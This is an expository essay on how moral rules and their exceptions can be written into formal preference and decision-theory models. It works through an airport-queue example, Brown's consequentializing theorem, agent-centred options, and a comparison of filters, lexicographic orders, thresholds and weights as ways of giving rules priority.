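# Representing Moral Rules and Their Exceptions in Models of Preference

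## What preference models contain and what moral rules add

A preference model is a formal description of how an agent ranks the things it might choose. Economists use these models to explain behaviour, and computer scientists use them to build programs that choose on someone's behalf. The usual model ranks options by their outcomes. Moral rules do not fit easily into this scheme. "Do not jump the queue" forbids a kind of action, often regardless of its outcome, but almost everyone can think of a time when jumping the queue would be all right. Researchers in decision theory, moral philosophy, deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) and artificial intelligence have proposed ways to write such rules and their exceptions into a formal model.

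### Options, preferences and utility

The standard model begins with options, the actions open to an agent, and outcomes, the states of affairs that follow from them. A preference relation compares options or outcomes in pairs. "A ≽ B" means that A is at least as good as B. If B ≽ A also holds, the two are equally good; otherwise, A is strictly better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a person's or group's subjective comparative evaluation, but logicians use the same notation for betterness that isn't tied to any particular person's wishes. Moral applications need that wider reading, with ≽ meaning "morally at least as good as".

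Theorists usually impose two conditions. Completeness requires that any two options be comparable, so that A ≽ B, or B ≽ A, or both. Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. If a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap she considers an improvement, a dealer can keep trading her the same three stamps until her money runs out. Completeness is harder to defend, particularly when the stakes are moral. A person may be unable to say whether the death of one friend would be worse than the deaths of two acquaintances, and many philosophers doubt that she must have a view to be rational.

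If both conditions hold and the set of options is finite, one can assign each option a number, its utility, such that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. These numbers represent only the order of the options, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 carry the same information as 1, 2 and 300.

Choice under risk requires more, because the agent must weigh how much better one outcome is than another against how likely each is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. Somebody ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1, then offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two. Suppose she is indifferent when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. Bangkok must then be worth as much to her as the lottery, whose expected utility is the sum of its prizes' utilities,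 each multiplied by its probability:

(1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 3/4.

According to expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty, an agent should prefer whichever option has the highest such sum.

This is a thin notion of rationality. Someone can satisfy every condition so far while pushing in front of other people at every opportunity, provided she is consistent about it. Each agent's utilities are also measured on a separate scale. Two people with the same ranking and the same attitude to every lottery may still differ enormously in how much they care, so the model alone doesn't justify adding one person's gain to another's loss. Anyone who wants to total the welfare of people in a queue needs a further assumption about how their utilities compare.

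### From rankings to permissions

Moral verdicts are usually permissions or prohibitions, which a ranking expresses only indirectly. In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) instead use a rightness function, which takes the set S of available options and returns the subset R(S) of those that are morally permissible. It has the same mathematical form as the choice function in economics, which returns the options an agent does choose or could rationally choose. If R(S) contains a single option, that option is obligatory. If R(S) is empty, the agent faces a moral dilemma and will act wrongly whatever she does.

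Dietrich and List let the verdict depend on the whole context of choice, which can include local custom or past events as well as the available options. Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) adds a subscript for the agent, so Rᵢ(S) is the set of options permissible for person i.

Any complete and transitive preference relation yields a rightness function, at least for a finite set of options, by way of the formula

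R(S) = {x in S : x ≽ y for every y in S}.

A ranking of options gives a rightness function on which an option is permissible when it is at least as good as every other available option. Some rightness functions, however, do not match any ranking.

### Rules, violations and exceptions

A rule, or norm, requires or prohibits a kind of action. An agent violates a prohibition by doing what it forbids, even with a good justification. An exception is a case in which acting against the rule is permissible. *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, a study of judgements about queue-cutting, describes people as deciding that an accepted norm "ought not to apply in particular circumstances". An exception can also be understood as a case in which the rule still applies but something more important outweighs it.

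Rules differ in how much it takes to justify breaking them. Rawling, in *Deontology*, separates absolute constraints from threshold constraints. An absolute constraint against killing the innocent forbids it even when one killing is the only way to prevent many others. A threshold constraint forbids it up to some level of disaster, perhaps the deaths of thousands, beyond which killing may become permissible or even required. Rawling also describes the reason not to break an absolute constraint as infinitely strong, and the reason not to break a threshold constraint as finite, though still stronger than a count of the good and harm done would warrant. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) uses the word "constraint" in a sense that excludes duties arising from special relationships, such as those to one's children. This doesn't exclude the queue rule, because people owe it to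 strangers.

Consequentialists hold that an action is right when it brings about the best available outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that, for deontologists, a choice is right because it conforms to a moral norm, so some choices are wrong however good their effects. The contrast is less sharp than these definitions suggest, because a consequentialist may count breaking a promise as itself a bad feature of the outcome.

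### A traveller at airport security

Twenty people are waiting in line for airport security. A traveller whose flight leaves in twenty minutes arrives at the back, where the wait is half an hour, and asks to go to the front. If she does, each person waiting loses one minute. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) gave survey participants a similar case and another in which the flight leaves in three hours. If one is willing to compare across people, a missed flight is clearly worse than twenty lost minutes, so letting her through ranks higher by outcome. Most of the queue would probably agree. Small changes to the story can easily break this agreement, and they bring out seven things that one might want a model to represent.

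Suppose instead that the traveller has three hours to spare, but is a consultant who can use the saved half hour very profitably. Her gain may again exceed the twenty lost minutes, in which case she would again go to the front if we ranked the options by outcomes. Anyone who takes the rule seriously will tell her to wait. The first test of a model is whether it can give a rule this kind of priority over outcomes.

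A model that always let the rule win would pass that test, but it would make the traveller with twenty minutes miss her flight. So a model must also handle exceptions (test 2), and a list of exceptions drawn up in advance is unlikely to be enough. Awad and colleagues point out that explicit rules tend to be too general for unusual cases, while a system that learns from examples will go wrong when an exception is unlike anything in its training data.

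Now let the airport open a separate lane for late passengers, just as quick as going to the front. With the lane available, it is no longer acceptable for her to step ahead of twenty strangers. Waiting her turn, at her own expense, is permissible either way. In the notation above,

R({front, wait}) = {front, wait}

R({front, wait, lane}) = {wait, lane}.

In the first line, "front" ranks equally with "wait", and in the second it ranks below, although only the other available options have changed. Test 3 checks whether a model's verdicts can depend on the available options in this way.

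The fourth test concerns who commits the violation. Suppose that two other passengers, neither of them late, are about to push in, and the traveller can block them both only by pushing in herself. If violations are bad outcomes to minimise, she should push in, since one violation is fewer than two. Many deontologists disagree. In Brown's graver example, someone else will kill two people unless you kill one innocent person, and on the view that rights constrain each agent's own conduct, you must still not kill. This view is agent-relative, because it gives each agent the aim of avoiding their own violations. It faces an objection known as the paradox of deontology: if violations are so bad, why forbid an act that would reduce their number? A model that passes this test does not answer the objection, but it lets us state what the two sides disagree about.

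So far the traveller has known whether she was breaking the rule. Suppose now that she sees a short line off to one side, cannot tell whether it is a separate lane or the head of the main queue, and puts the chance of a violation at one in ten. If a violation counts as a loss of utility, expected utility theory multiplies that loss by a tenth. It is much less clear how to treat a rule that takes priority over outcomes. If even a one-in-a-million chance of a violation has the same priority, she can do almost nothing. If it does not, someone has to specify where the priority stops. Brown sets this problem aside for simplicity and considers only what is right given the actual outcomes. A model meant to guide people in an airport cannot do that, so test 5 covers violations that are merely probable.

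Test 6 is about what happens afterwards. Even if the traveller was right to go to the front, she seems to owe the others an explanation and perhaps an apology, which she would not owe had she waited. In a parallel case from Rawling, you must break a fairly trivial promise to take up a great career opportunity, and Rawling advises breaking it and apologizing later. It is debatable whether this case counts as an exception. If morality requires whatever you have most moral reason to do, then keeping the promise was still morally required, and a reason of self-interest outweighed the moral one. A rightness function cannot represent any of this, because it puts "front" and "wait" in the same set of permissible options without marking that going to the front broke a rule. The omission is more serious when the violation was unjustified. The consultant who pushed in with three hours to spare still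 ought to do something about it, and a list of what she should have done instead is little help in deciding what.

Finally, two people in the queue may agree that the traveller should go ahead but have different reasons. One adds up the minutes gained and lost, while the other thinks that anybody can be late one day and that everyone in the line would accept a practice of letting late passengers through. Dietrich and List call a theory's verdicts its deontic content and argue that a theory also explains those verdicts. Saying that going to the front is permissible because it ranks at least as high as waiting explains very little, since it leaves out why it has that rank. The two reasons can also lead to different verdicts in new cases. If fifty late passengers an hour began asking to go ahead, the person who thought about a shared practice might well change her mind, while the sum for any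 single traveller could stay the same. Test 7 is whether a model represents the reason for a verdict as well as the verdict.

### What a model of this kind is for

How much it matters that a model fails one of these tests depends on what the model is for. Awad and colleagues describe their work as descriptive ethics, a study of what people think is right or wrong, and a model for that purpose should reproduce people's judgements, inconsistencies included. Dietrich and List, like Brown, are concerned with theories of what is in fact permissible, and a survey in which most respondents disagreed would not refute such a theory. The third use is to instruct a machine. Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, propose adapting existing preference models for this. They argue that ethical principles "define the same kind of structures as preferences", by which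 they mean priority orderings over possible decisions. The example of the lane for late passengers already casts some doubt on that premise.

Success at one of these jobs does not guarantee success at the others. Awad and colleagues hope that a model of human judgement will help engineers build machines that can identify when to break a rule, and it may. But using the model's predictions as instructions assumes that a machine should treat whatever most people accept as acceptable, and predictive accuracy cannot establish that assumption.

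A correct account of rightness does not necessarily make a good set of instructions either. Brown separates a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure and gives the example of falling asleep, which people do less well when they aim at it. In Brown's model, the outcome of an action is an entire possible world, and no agent can know which world will follow from what it does. Loreggia and colleagues want a machine to be able to explain why it judged one action more ethical than another, which is one reason they have reservations about learning ethics purely from examples. They also want it to decide in time, and they warn that in conditional preference networks, one of the formats they consider, finding the better of two options can take too long for an emergency.

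## Writing the violation into the outcome, and what one ranking cannot express

The simplest way to bring a moral rule into a preference model is to count breaking the rule as part of the outcome. If the traveller goes to the front, the outcome includes queue-jumping and can rank lower for that reason, while the rest of the model stays the same. Philosophers call this consequentializing, which means restating a rule-based theory as a ranking of outcomes that yields the same verdicts. Brown quotes a method James Dreier published in 1993, which is to take the features of an action that are relevant under the theory and build them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, then in the restated version "that a promise has been broken is a bad consequence".

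The recipe requires a broad notion of an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, it is now standard to include everything that would be the case if the agent performed the action, including the action itself, its motive and any relevant past events. Utilitarians have tended to count only what an action causes, which leaves out the fact that the action breaks a promise.

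Some invented numbers show how this works at the airport. Let each minute that someone in the queue loses cost 1 unit, let a missed flight cost 500, let the consultant's half hour be worth 100, and let jumping the queue cost 200 in itself. With three hours to spare, the consultant compares

wait: 0

front: 100 − 20 − 200 = −120

and should wait. For the traveller whose flight leaves in twenty minutes, waiting comes to −500 and going to the front to −20 − 200 = −220, so she should go ahead. The rule takes priority over an ordinary gain and still gives way in an emergency, which means that one utility function passes tests 1 and 2, at least on these two cases. Dreier leaves the size of the penalty open. For an absolute constraint, he gives violations a weight that comes before everything else, so that no other gain can make up for one.

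Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that the recipe works for any plausible non-consequentialist theory. A mechanical version of it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the Footian Procedure, builds the ranking from the theory's verdicts. It places the outcome of every act that the theory permits above the outcome of every available alternative that the theory forbids. The procedure fails when no single ranking fits all the verdicts at once.

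### Brown's three conditions

Brown tries to make consequentializing as easy as possible and shows that it still has limits. He uses "the good" to mean whatever agents ought to maximize, so even a ranking that looks odd as an account of goodness can qualify. This doesn't make consequentialism true by definition, because there may be nothing that all agents ought to maximize. Brown compares it with the eighteenth-century theory that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston. Any substance that they all released would have counted as phlogiston, but the theory was false because there is no such substance.

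As before, the outcome of each action is an entire possible world, and Rᵢ(S) contains the worlds in S that agent i is permitted to bring about. S is always finite and non-empty. R maximizes a ranking ≽ if applying the earlier formula for turning a ranking into permissions to ≽ yields Rᵢ(S) for every agent i and every set S.

Brown defines a theory as consequentialist if its rightness function, R, maximizes exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds. The central result is that R does so if and only if it satisfies three conditions.

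Agent Neutrality: Rᵢ(S) = Rⱼ(S) for any agents i and j. The same worlds in S are permissible whoever is choosing.

No Moral Dilemmas: Rᵢ(S) ≠ ∅. At least one option is always permissible.

Dominance is the condition that if S and T both contain x and y, and x is in Rᵢ(S) while y is not, then y is not in Rᵢ(T). In other words, if x is right and y is wrong in one set of options, then y is wrong in every set that contains them both.

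A single ranking produces all three. It is the same for every agent. A finite set always has at least one member that ranks at least as high as all the others. And if x is permissible in S while y is not, then x ranks strictly above y, so y cannot be at the top of any set that contains x.

For the other direction, we build the ranking from choices between two worlds. Let x ≽ y mean that x is permissible when x and y are the only options. This relation is complete because No Moral Dilemmas requires at least one of any pair to be permissible. Suppose transitivity failed, so that x ≽ y and y ≽ z but not x ≽ z. Then z is permissible and x is wrong in {x, z}, so by Dominance x is also wrong in {x, y, z}. If y were permissible in {x, y, z}, Dominance would make x wrong in {x, y}, contrary to x ≽ y. So y is also wrong in {x, y, z}, and the same reasoning applied to y and z shows that z is wrong.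 Nothing in {x, y, z} is then permissible, which contradicts No Moral Dilemmas.

A similar argument shows that the permissible worlds in any larger set are exactly those ranked highest in that set, and Agent Neutrality extends the ranking from one agent to all agents. The ranking is unique, because two different rankings would disagree about some pair of worlds, and at most one of them could match R's verdict when an agent has to choose between those two worlds.

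### Killing one to stop two killings

On the view discussed earlier, you must not kill one innocent person even to stop someone else from killing two. Brown contrasts this with what Robert Nozick called a utilitarianism of rights, which holds that rights violations are bad and that everyone should minimize them. That theory follows Dreier's recipe and has a single ranking, but it requires you to kill the one, because it ranks two killings below one.

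In world a, you kill one person and the other agent kills nobody. In world b, you kill nobody and the other agent kills two. You must choose b. If the other agent faced the same pair of worlds, the same constraint would oblige him to choose a:

R_you({a, b}) = {b}

R_other({a, b}) = {a}.

Agent Neutrality fails, and no single ranking of a and b works for both of you. But the example assumes that both agents could face the same two worlds. Brown concedes that if we counted only realistic choices, there might be no world that two people could each choose, and Agent Neutrality would then rule nothing out.

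The usual reply is to give each agent a separate ranking. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's example, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one of his own. One broken promise is better than two from a neutral point of view. But Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so on this proposal he should rank the outcome in which he keeps his word above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs. Such a ranking may also need to be indexed to time. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder considers a constraint against lying now even to prevent many future lies. If the constraint applies even when those future lies would be the agent's own, her ranking must treat a lie today as far worse than a lie next week, which an opponent may reasonably find hard to believe.

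Brown examines a version with one ranking over pairs, each made up of a world and a person. Similarly, two runners in a race share the goal of winning, although a different finish would achieve it for each. But nobody ever has to choose between (a, you) and (b, the other agent), so one could reorder such pairs without changing any verdict. So if R maximizes one ranking of this kind, it maximizes many, but consequentialism as Brown defines it requires exactly one.

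This is a good objection to the claim that there is a single good that we all ought to maximize, but it matters much less to someone who only needs the verdicts. The proof above uses Agent Neutrality only to extend one agent's ranking to the others. Without it, every agent whose verdicts satisfy No Moral Dilemmas and Dominance still has exactly one ranking, ≽ᵢ, and a model that stores a ranking for each agent passes test 4.

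### When every option is wrong

Suppose the traveller has promised her sister to be on this flight and a friend never to push into a queue again. On an absolutist view that forbids breaking any promise, going to the front and waiting are both wrong, so R({front, wait}) = ∅. No complete ranking gives this result, because one of the two options must be at least as good as the other. Brown's own example is a theory of absolute rights under which a person sometimes cannot avoid violating a right.

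Dreier denies that a theory with such verdicts is plausible. Anyone who would rather keep the dilemma might give up completeness instead. If neither option is at least as good as the other, then no option in the set ranks at least as high as all the others, and the formula returns the empty set.

Brown thinks that this gets the idea of the best wrong. Imagine that someone promises to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral. Later you learn that the cathedral is not at least as impressive as Stonehenge, although Stonehenge is not more impressive than the cathedral either. You have no grounds for complaint, since nothing surpasses what you saw. By the same standard, an option is one of the best if no alternative is better, and the permissible options are

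{x in S : no y in S is strictly better than x}.

A finite set always contains at least one such option, so the dilemma disappears again.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin Peterson has suggested using a cycle. If A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, then every option is worse than some other and all three are wrong. This gives up transitivity. It also does not help with the traveller, who has only two options, because a cycle needs at least three. Dietrich and List get an empty set of permissible options more directly, by using a relation "≽" that does not hold between an act that violates a right and itself. This works, but "≽" can then no longer mean "at least as good as", since every act is at least as good as itself.

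### Satisficing and the biggest slice of cake

Dominance is perhaps the least intuitive of the conditions, as Brown admits, and several kinds of theory break it. A satisficing theory permits any option that is good enough, even when a better one is available. In Brown's version, an option is right if its total well-being is at least 0.8 times that of every alternative. An agent faces two situations, with two worlds in common:

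| World | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 100, right | 100, right |
| w₂ | 80, wrong | 80, right |
| w₃ | 120, right | not available |
| w₄ | not available | 60, wrong |

In situation 1 the threshold is 0.8 × 120 = 96, and w₂ falls below it. In situation 2 the threshold is 0.8 × 100 = 80, which w₂ just reaches. Since w₁ is available and right in both situations, Dominance would require w₂ to be wrong in both.

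Dietrich and List discuss a case of Amartya Sen's that turns on manners. A guest may take any slice of cake except the biggest:

R({big, medium, small}) = {medium, small}

R({medium, small}) = {small}.

The first line requires the medium and small slices to be equally good, and the second requires the small one to be better. These verdicts are menu-dependent, meaning that how two options compare changes with what else is available.

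The airport's lane for late passengers also breaks Dominance, but adding the lane makes going to the front impermissible, whereas adding a slice of cake makes the medium slice permissible. A ranking with gaps can represent the lane case but not the cake case. Suppose taking the lane is better than going to the front, and waiting is incomparable with both. If an option is permissible whenever no available option is better, then going to the front and waiting are both permissible when they are the only options, and opening the lane rules out only going to the front. Satisficing fits the same scheme if one world counts as worse than another only when it has less than 80% of the other's well-being.

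No such ranking exists for the cake. The small slice would have to be better than the medium one, because it rules out the medium slice when only those two are on the plate. But it also could not be better, because it doesn't rule out the medium slice when the big one is there too.

Brown also objects to rankings with gaps because, again, there are too many of them. Two different worlds with a well-being of 100 each might be equally good or incomparable, and a satisficing theory gives the same verdicts either way. As before, this counts against the claim that the theory has a single good to maximize, but we can still use one of these rankings to work out what is permissible.

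### Describing the options more finely

One might answer that taking a medium slice when it is the biggest on the plate is a different option from taking it when there is a bigger one. Dietrich and List show that this approach can reproduce any set of verdicts, however they vary with the menu. Suppose we replace every option x with a pair ⟨x, K⟩, where K is the whole context in which the agent is choosing, so that no option occurs in more than one context. We can then rank the permissible pairs in each context equally with one another and above the impermissible ones. Dominance no longer rules out any set of verdicts, because no two options appear together more than once.

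The ranking now only restates the verdicts. If the host brings out a fourth slice, the context changes and every option in it is new, so nobody can rank those options without first deciding which are permissible. Making the ranking depend on the set of available options has the same defect. Brown rejects that proposal for the further reason that, as with the pairs of worlds and people, many rankings would fit equally well.

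A more modest redescription works better. It records only whether the guest takes the biggest slice on offer, and ranks not taking it above taking it. This yields both of Sen's verdicts and also covers larger numbers of slices. Dreier's recipe generalizes in the same way when it adds "a promise has been broken" to the outcome, since promises are broken in many different situations. But the formalism does not help find the right feature. Whoever writes "takes the biggest slice" into the outcome already knows the rule of politeness. For the airport, the modeler would need something like "goes to the front although an equally quick lane is open", and more clauses as more exceptions were found. Dietrich and List prefer to leave the options as they are and treat such features as relations between an option and its context, so that one can still ask whether the same act would be permissible in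 another context.

### Permission to do less than the best

Someone who holds the last ticket to a play's final performance may use it herself, even if another person would enjoy the evening somewhat more. Philosophers call such a permission an agent-centred option. Lazar argues in *Duty and Doubt* that a model with one utility function and a rule to maximize it cannot represent these permissions. If giving the ticket away has the higher utility, she must give it away. If the two options have exactly equal utility, she may do either, but then the slightest increase in the other person's enjoyment would oblige her to give the ticket away, when the permission should still let her use it.

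Lazar takes an example from Frances Kamm that makes the difficulty precise. You may go golfing rather than save a drowning child at high risk to yourself. You may save the child at that risk rather than keep an appointment. But you may not go golfing rather than keep the appointment. If "x ≽ y" means that you may choose x over y, then

golf ≽ rescue, rescue ≽ appointment, and appointment ≻ golf,

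which no transitive ranking allows.

In Lazar's view, reasons have two kinds of strength. Their justifying strength is their power to make an act permissible, and their requiring strength is their power to make it wrong not to do the act. Three cases show the difference. You may divert a runaway trolley from a track with ten people on it to a track with two. If you can stop only one of two trolleys, you may save your son rather than ten strangers. But you may not save your son by diverting a trolley towards two people. On a single scale, saving ten people outweighs not killing two, and saving your son outweighs saving ten, so saving your son would have to outweigh not killing two, contrary to the third case.

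This argument assumes that each consideration weighs the same in all three cases, but a ranking of whole outcomes doesn't have to respect that. The three cases involve six different outcomes, which could be ranked to get every verdict right. Kamm's example is harder to answer this way, since the same three acts recur in different pairs. Lazar accepts that any moral theory probably does supply a ranking of outcomes. The mistake is to combine that ranking with a maximizing rule, at least if the model must also cover choices under risk.

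Some consequentializers respond by using two rankings. On Theodore Sider's self/other utilitarianism, an act is permissible unless some alternative does more good both in total and for people other than the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry applies this to a person with one aspirin, who can relieve her own severe headache or a stranger's mild one. Taking the aspirin herself does more good in total, but giving it away does more good for others, so she may do either.

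The theory permits self-sacrifice of this kind, but it doesn't let her favour herself. Suppose she has two painkillers and needs both to relieve her pain, while two strangers with the same pain need only one each. Giving the tablets away is better on both rankings, so she would have to do it. A variant called Schefflerian utilitarianism replaces the plain total with one that multiplies the agent's own utility by ten. Counting each person's relief as one unit, the options are

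take both tablets: 0 for others, 10 on the weighted total

give both away: 2 for others, 2 on the weighted total.

Neither option is better than the other in both respects, so both are permissible. The entry acknowledges that the multiplier of ten seems arbitrary. The proposal also supports Lazar's point, because it gets the verdicts right by giving up on a single ranking.

Merging the two rankings into one afterwards would not work either. Brown shows this for Sider's theory with three outcomes, (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the first number is the agent's well-being and the second is another person's. When all three are available, the agent may choose (0, 1) but not (1, 0). Without (1, 1), the agent may choose either, which violates Dominance.

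### What matching verdicts prove

If someone uses enough indices and extra rankings to reproduce all the verdicts of a rule-based theory, Dreier regards the original and the copy as one theory in two notations, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Schroeder explains the argument using John Rawls's view that equality in an outcome helps to make an act right without making the outcome good. If a consequentialist calls equality good but gives it exactly the same role in deciding what to do, Dreier thinks the consequentialist and Rawls have nothing left to disagree about. This view reflects a suspicion that we have no idea of a good outcome apart from our idea of what to choose.

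Portmore instead finds something compelling in the idea that one may always bring about the best outcome, and he hopes to combine it with verdicts that people can accept. Schroeder points out that Portmore and Dreier cannot both be right, because if a rule-based theory and its consequentialist counterpart are the same theory, neither can be more attractive than the other. Portmore holds that theories with identical verdicts can differ over what makes an act right.

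That leaves him with a problem too. Sachs (2008) argues in *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?* that once someone has worked out a ranking on which a rule-based theory always permits the best outcome, defenders of that theory can usually adopt the ranking too. They can then accept the compelling thought and still hold that acts are wrong because they break rules.

Schroeder argues, against Dreier, that goodness can be one of several things that make an act worth choosing. Nozick described a theory that directs us to maximize the happiness of all living beings but forbids us to use or sacrifice human beings for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can offset another's loss, while the prohibition only separates acts that violate it from acts that don't. A defender of this theory who applies the word "good" only to happiness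 therefore marks a real difference between happiness and the prohibition.

A single ranking cannot show that difference. Schroeder describes acts that are "better-but-wrong", such as a doctor secretly vaccinating children against their parents' wishes, or a lawyer tricking a dying billionaire into leaving her fortune to a good cause. In a single ranking, these acts come, at best, just below the least good permissible act, next to acts like giving slightly too little to charity. The consultant at the airport is in the same position. Her act scored −120 in the sums above, and so would an act that broke no rule but did 120 units of harm. A model that recorded her act's net gain of 80 and its one violation separately would preserve the distinction.

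Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, denies that the verdicts match. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee, but not for the reasons that would move a decent person. For an Aristotelian, the gangster does what a just person would do but does not act justly. For a Kantian, he acts in accordance with duty but not from duty. Hurley counts these as verdicts on the action, and a ranking that records only whether the gangster pays will miss them. If the outcome also includes his reasons, so that the best outcome is his paying for the right reasons, the verdicts agree. But Hurley argues that the ranking then merely restates the Aristotelian or Kantian theory and has no consequentialist content of its own.

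The scope of this objection depends on whether acting for the wrong reason is a fault in the act or in the person, and Hurley acknowledges that interpreters of Kant disagree about this. Either way, a rightness function over options like "front" and "wait" cannot represent the fault. It gives the same verdict on a traveller who waits out of consideration for the others and one who waits because a guard is watching.

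Some people consequentialize purely for convenience, to apply the tools of decision theory to a rule-based theory, and make no claim about why acts are right. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele, who have built models for this purpose, admit that their models misrepresent or obscure the justifications an agent could give. Schroeder thinks this convenience can have practical drawbacks too, and gives an example from health economics. In 1996 Christopher Murray set out how to construct the disability-adjusted life year, a measure of population health that economists use to compare programmes. He proposed to build an ethical value into the measure only if many people held it after deliberation and had persuasive reasons for it. He cited considerable evidence that most people care how health is shared out as well as how much of it there is, but he judged it conflicting and left distribution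 out. Economists know many ways to add a term for distribution, but the simplest version of the calculation only sums the benefits, and under Murray's criteria that version remained the default until there was a consensus for changing it.

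## How much priority a rule has: filters, lexicographic orders, thresholds and weights

A model that records violations and welfare as separate numbers also needs a procedure for comparing options. A filter removes every option that breaks the rule. A lexicographic order ranks options by violations and uses welfare only to break ties. With a threshold, the rule holds until enough welfare is at stake, and with a weight, each violation subtracts a fixed amount from an option's score. These procedures give the same result in easy cases but different results in harder ones, even when the agent knows exactly what will follow from each option.

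Suppose the traveller has plenty of time and faces two queues, one at security and one at passport control. Jumping either queue makes her 80 units better off and the people in it 20 worse off, a net gain of 60. She could also choose a slower line at security and lose 10. The last row of the table describes another day, when she will miss her flight unless she goes to the front of one queue.

| Option | Violations | Welfare, compared with waiting |
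|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Wait in the slower line | 0 | −10 |
| Jump one queue | 1 | 60 |
| Jump both queues | 2 | 120 |
| Jump one queue to catch the flight | 1 | 480 |

Let v(x) be the number of violations in option x, and w(x) its welfare.

- Filter: delete every option with v(x) > 0, then choose the highest w(x) among the rest.
- Lexicographic order: x beats y if v(x) is smaller, or if v(x) = v(y) and w(x) is larger.
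- Threshold of 100: the option with fewer violations wins unless the other has more than 100 extra units of welfare. If the violations are equal, welfare decides.
- Price of 100: rank the options by w(x) − 100v(x).

The next table gives the permissible option under each procedure. "None" means that every option is wrong.

| Available options | Filter | Lexicographic | Threshold | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
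| Wait, jump one | wait | wait | wait | wait |
| Wait, jump both | wait | wait | jump both | wait |
| Wait, jump one, jump both | wait | wait | none | wait |
| Jump one, jump both | none | jump one | jump one | jump one |
| Wait, jump one to catch the flight | wait | wait | jump one | jump one |

### Deleting the forbidden options

The filter corresponds to what Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called side constraints. A side constraint is not a goal to balance against other goals. It limits what one may do in pursuit of any goal. In the notation for rightness functions,

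R(S) = the options with the highest w(x) in {x in S : v(x) = 0}.

Welfare still matters, since it is the traveller's reason to wait in the ordinary line rather than the slower one. But no amount of welfare can restore an option the filter has deleted, so she waits even if she misses her flight. Absolutists accept such verdicts even when far more is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontological ethics cites Kant's endorsement of the saying "do justice though the world perish".

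The filter fails when every option violates the rule. Suppose a barrier lets passengers join the security line only halfway along, so the traveller must jump at least one queue to get through the airport. The filter deletes both of her options, leaving the empty set, which violates the condition Brown calls No Moral Dilemmas. Kant held that duties cannot conflict, but according to the encyclopedia entry, it is difficult to find reasons to believe this if morality consists of categorical norms.

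If a filter rejects every option, one patch is to restore them all and choose among them by welfare. The traveller, who cannot avoid jumping one queue, would then have to jump both. Restoring only the options with the fewest violations is better, and the filter then picks exactly what the lexicographic order picks from any set of options.

What a filter forbids also depends on how actions are grouped into options. Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, imagines Mary, who works in a prison where two prisoners are being unjustly tortured with electric current. She cannot stop the torture, but she can turn two dials. The first raises prisoner A's current and lowers B's by twice as much, and the second does the reverse. If each increase does 1 unit of harm, turning both dials leaves each prisoner 1 unit better off. Most people who accept constraints would say that Mary may not hurt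 one prisoner to give the other a somewhat larger benefit. A filter applied to each dial separately therefore forbids each turn, whether or not she makes the other. A filter applied to the net effect of both turns on each prisoner permits them, because neither prisoner ends up worse off.

Huemer thinks that a moral verdict cannot depend on whether we call Mary's behaviour one action or two, and that consequentialism is the most natural solution. A defender of the constraint might answer that the second turn harms nobody, because B's current still ends up lower than it began. Huemer replies with the case of a sadist who turns up the dial on a machine that is already failing. Her victim's pain still falls, but by less than it would have otherwise, and she plainly wrongs him. Appealing to consent doesn't solve the problem either, because a prisoner who deserves no torture may agree only to the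 one turn that helps him.

The same difficulty affects the other procedures. If Mary's two turns count as two violations, the lexicographic order also requires her to leave the dials alone, and so does any weight above 1 unit per violation. The modeller has to decide in advance whether to count violations by act or by the net effect on each person.

### Violations first, welfare second

A lexicographic order ranks options by violations first and uses welfare only to break ties, just as a dictionary uses the second letter of words only when the first letters match. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith calls one moral requirement lexically prior to another if we must uphold the first however many violations of the second this involves. The usual example is that nobody may take an innocent life to spare other people a mild headache, however many people would have one. Smith also cites Thomas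 Starkie, who claimed in 1824 that it is always wrong to convict an innocent person deliberately, however many guilty people one might convict in the process.

For the traveller with time to spare, this order ranks waiting first, then the slower line, then jumping one queue, then jumping both. It offers guidance where the filter offers none. Its weakness is that outcomes only break ties, so the 480 units at stake on the day of the flight make no difference, and 480 million wouldn't either. If she has to jump one queue anyway, no benefit to anyone could justify jumping the other. The order passes the first airport test, priority over outcomes, but fails the second because it allows no exceptions.

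How often welfare matters depends on how finely the model measures violations. If it counts them in whole numbers, many options tie, and the model then compares those options on welfare. But if it scores a violation's severity by the exact time other people lose, two ways of pushing in will almost never tie, so welfare will almost never matter.

It is tempting to get the same priority from a single number by making the penalty for a violation infinite. Jumping one queue and jumping both would then each score minus infinity, and the model would treat them as equally good. As Smith points out, one death and two deaths would also come out equally bad. A vector, or ordered list of numbers, avoids this. Each option gets the vector (−v, w):

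wait: (0, 0)

slower line: (0, −10)

jump one: (−1, 60)

jump both: (−2, 120).

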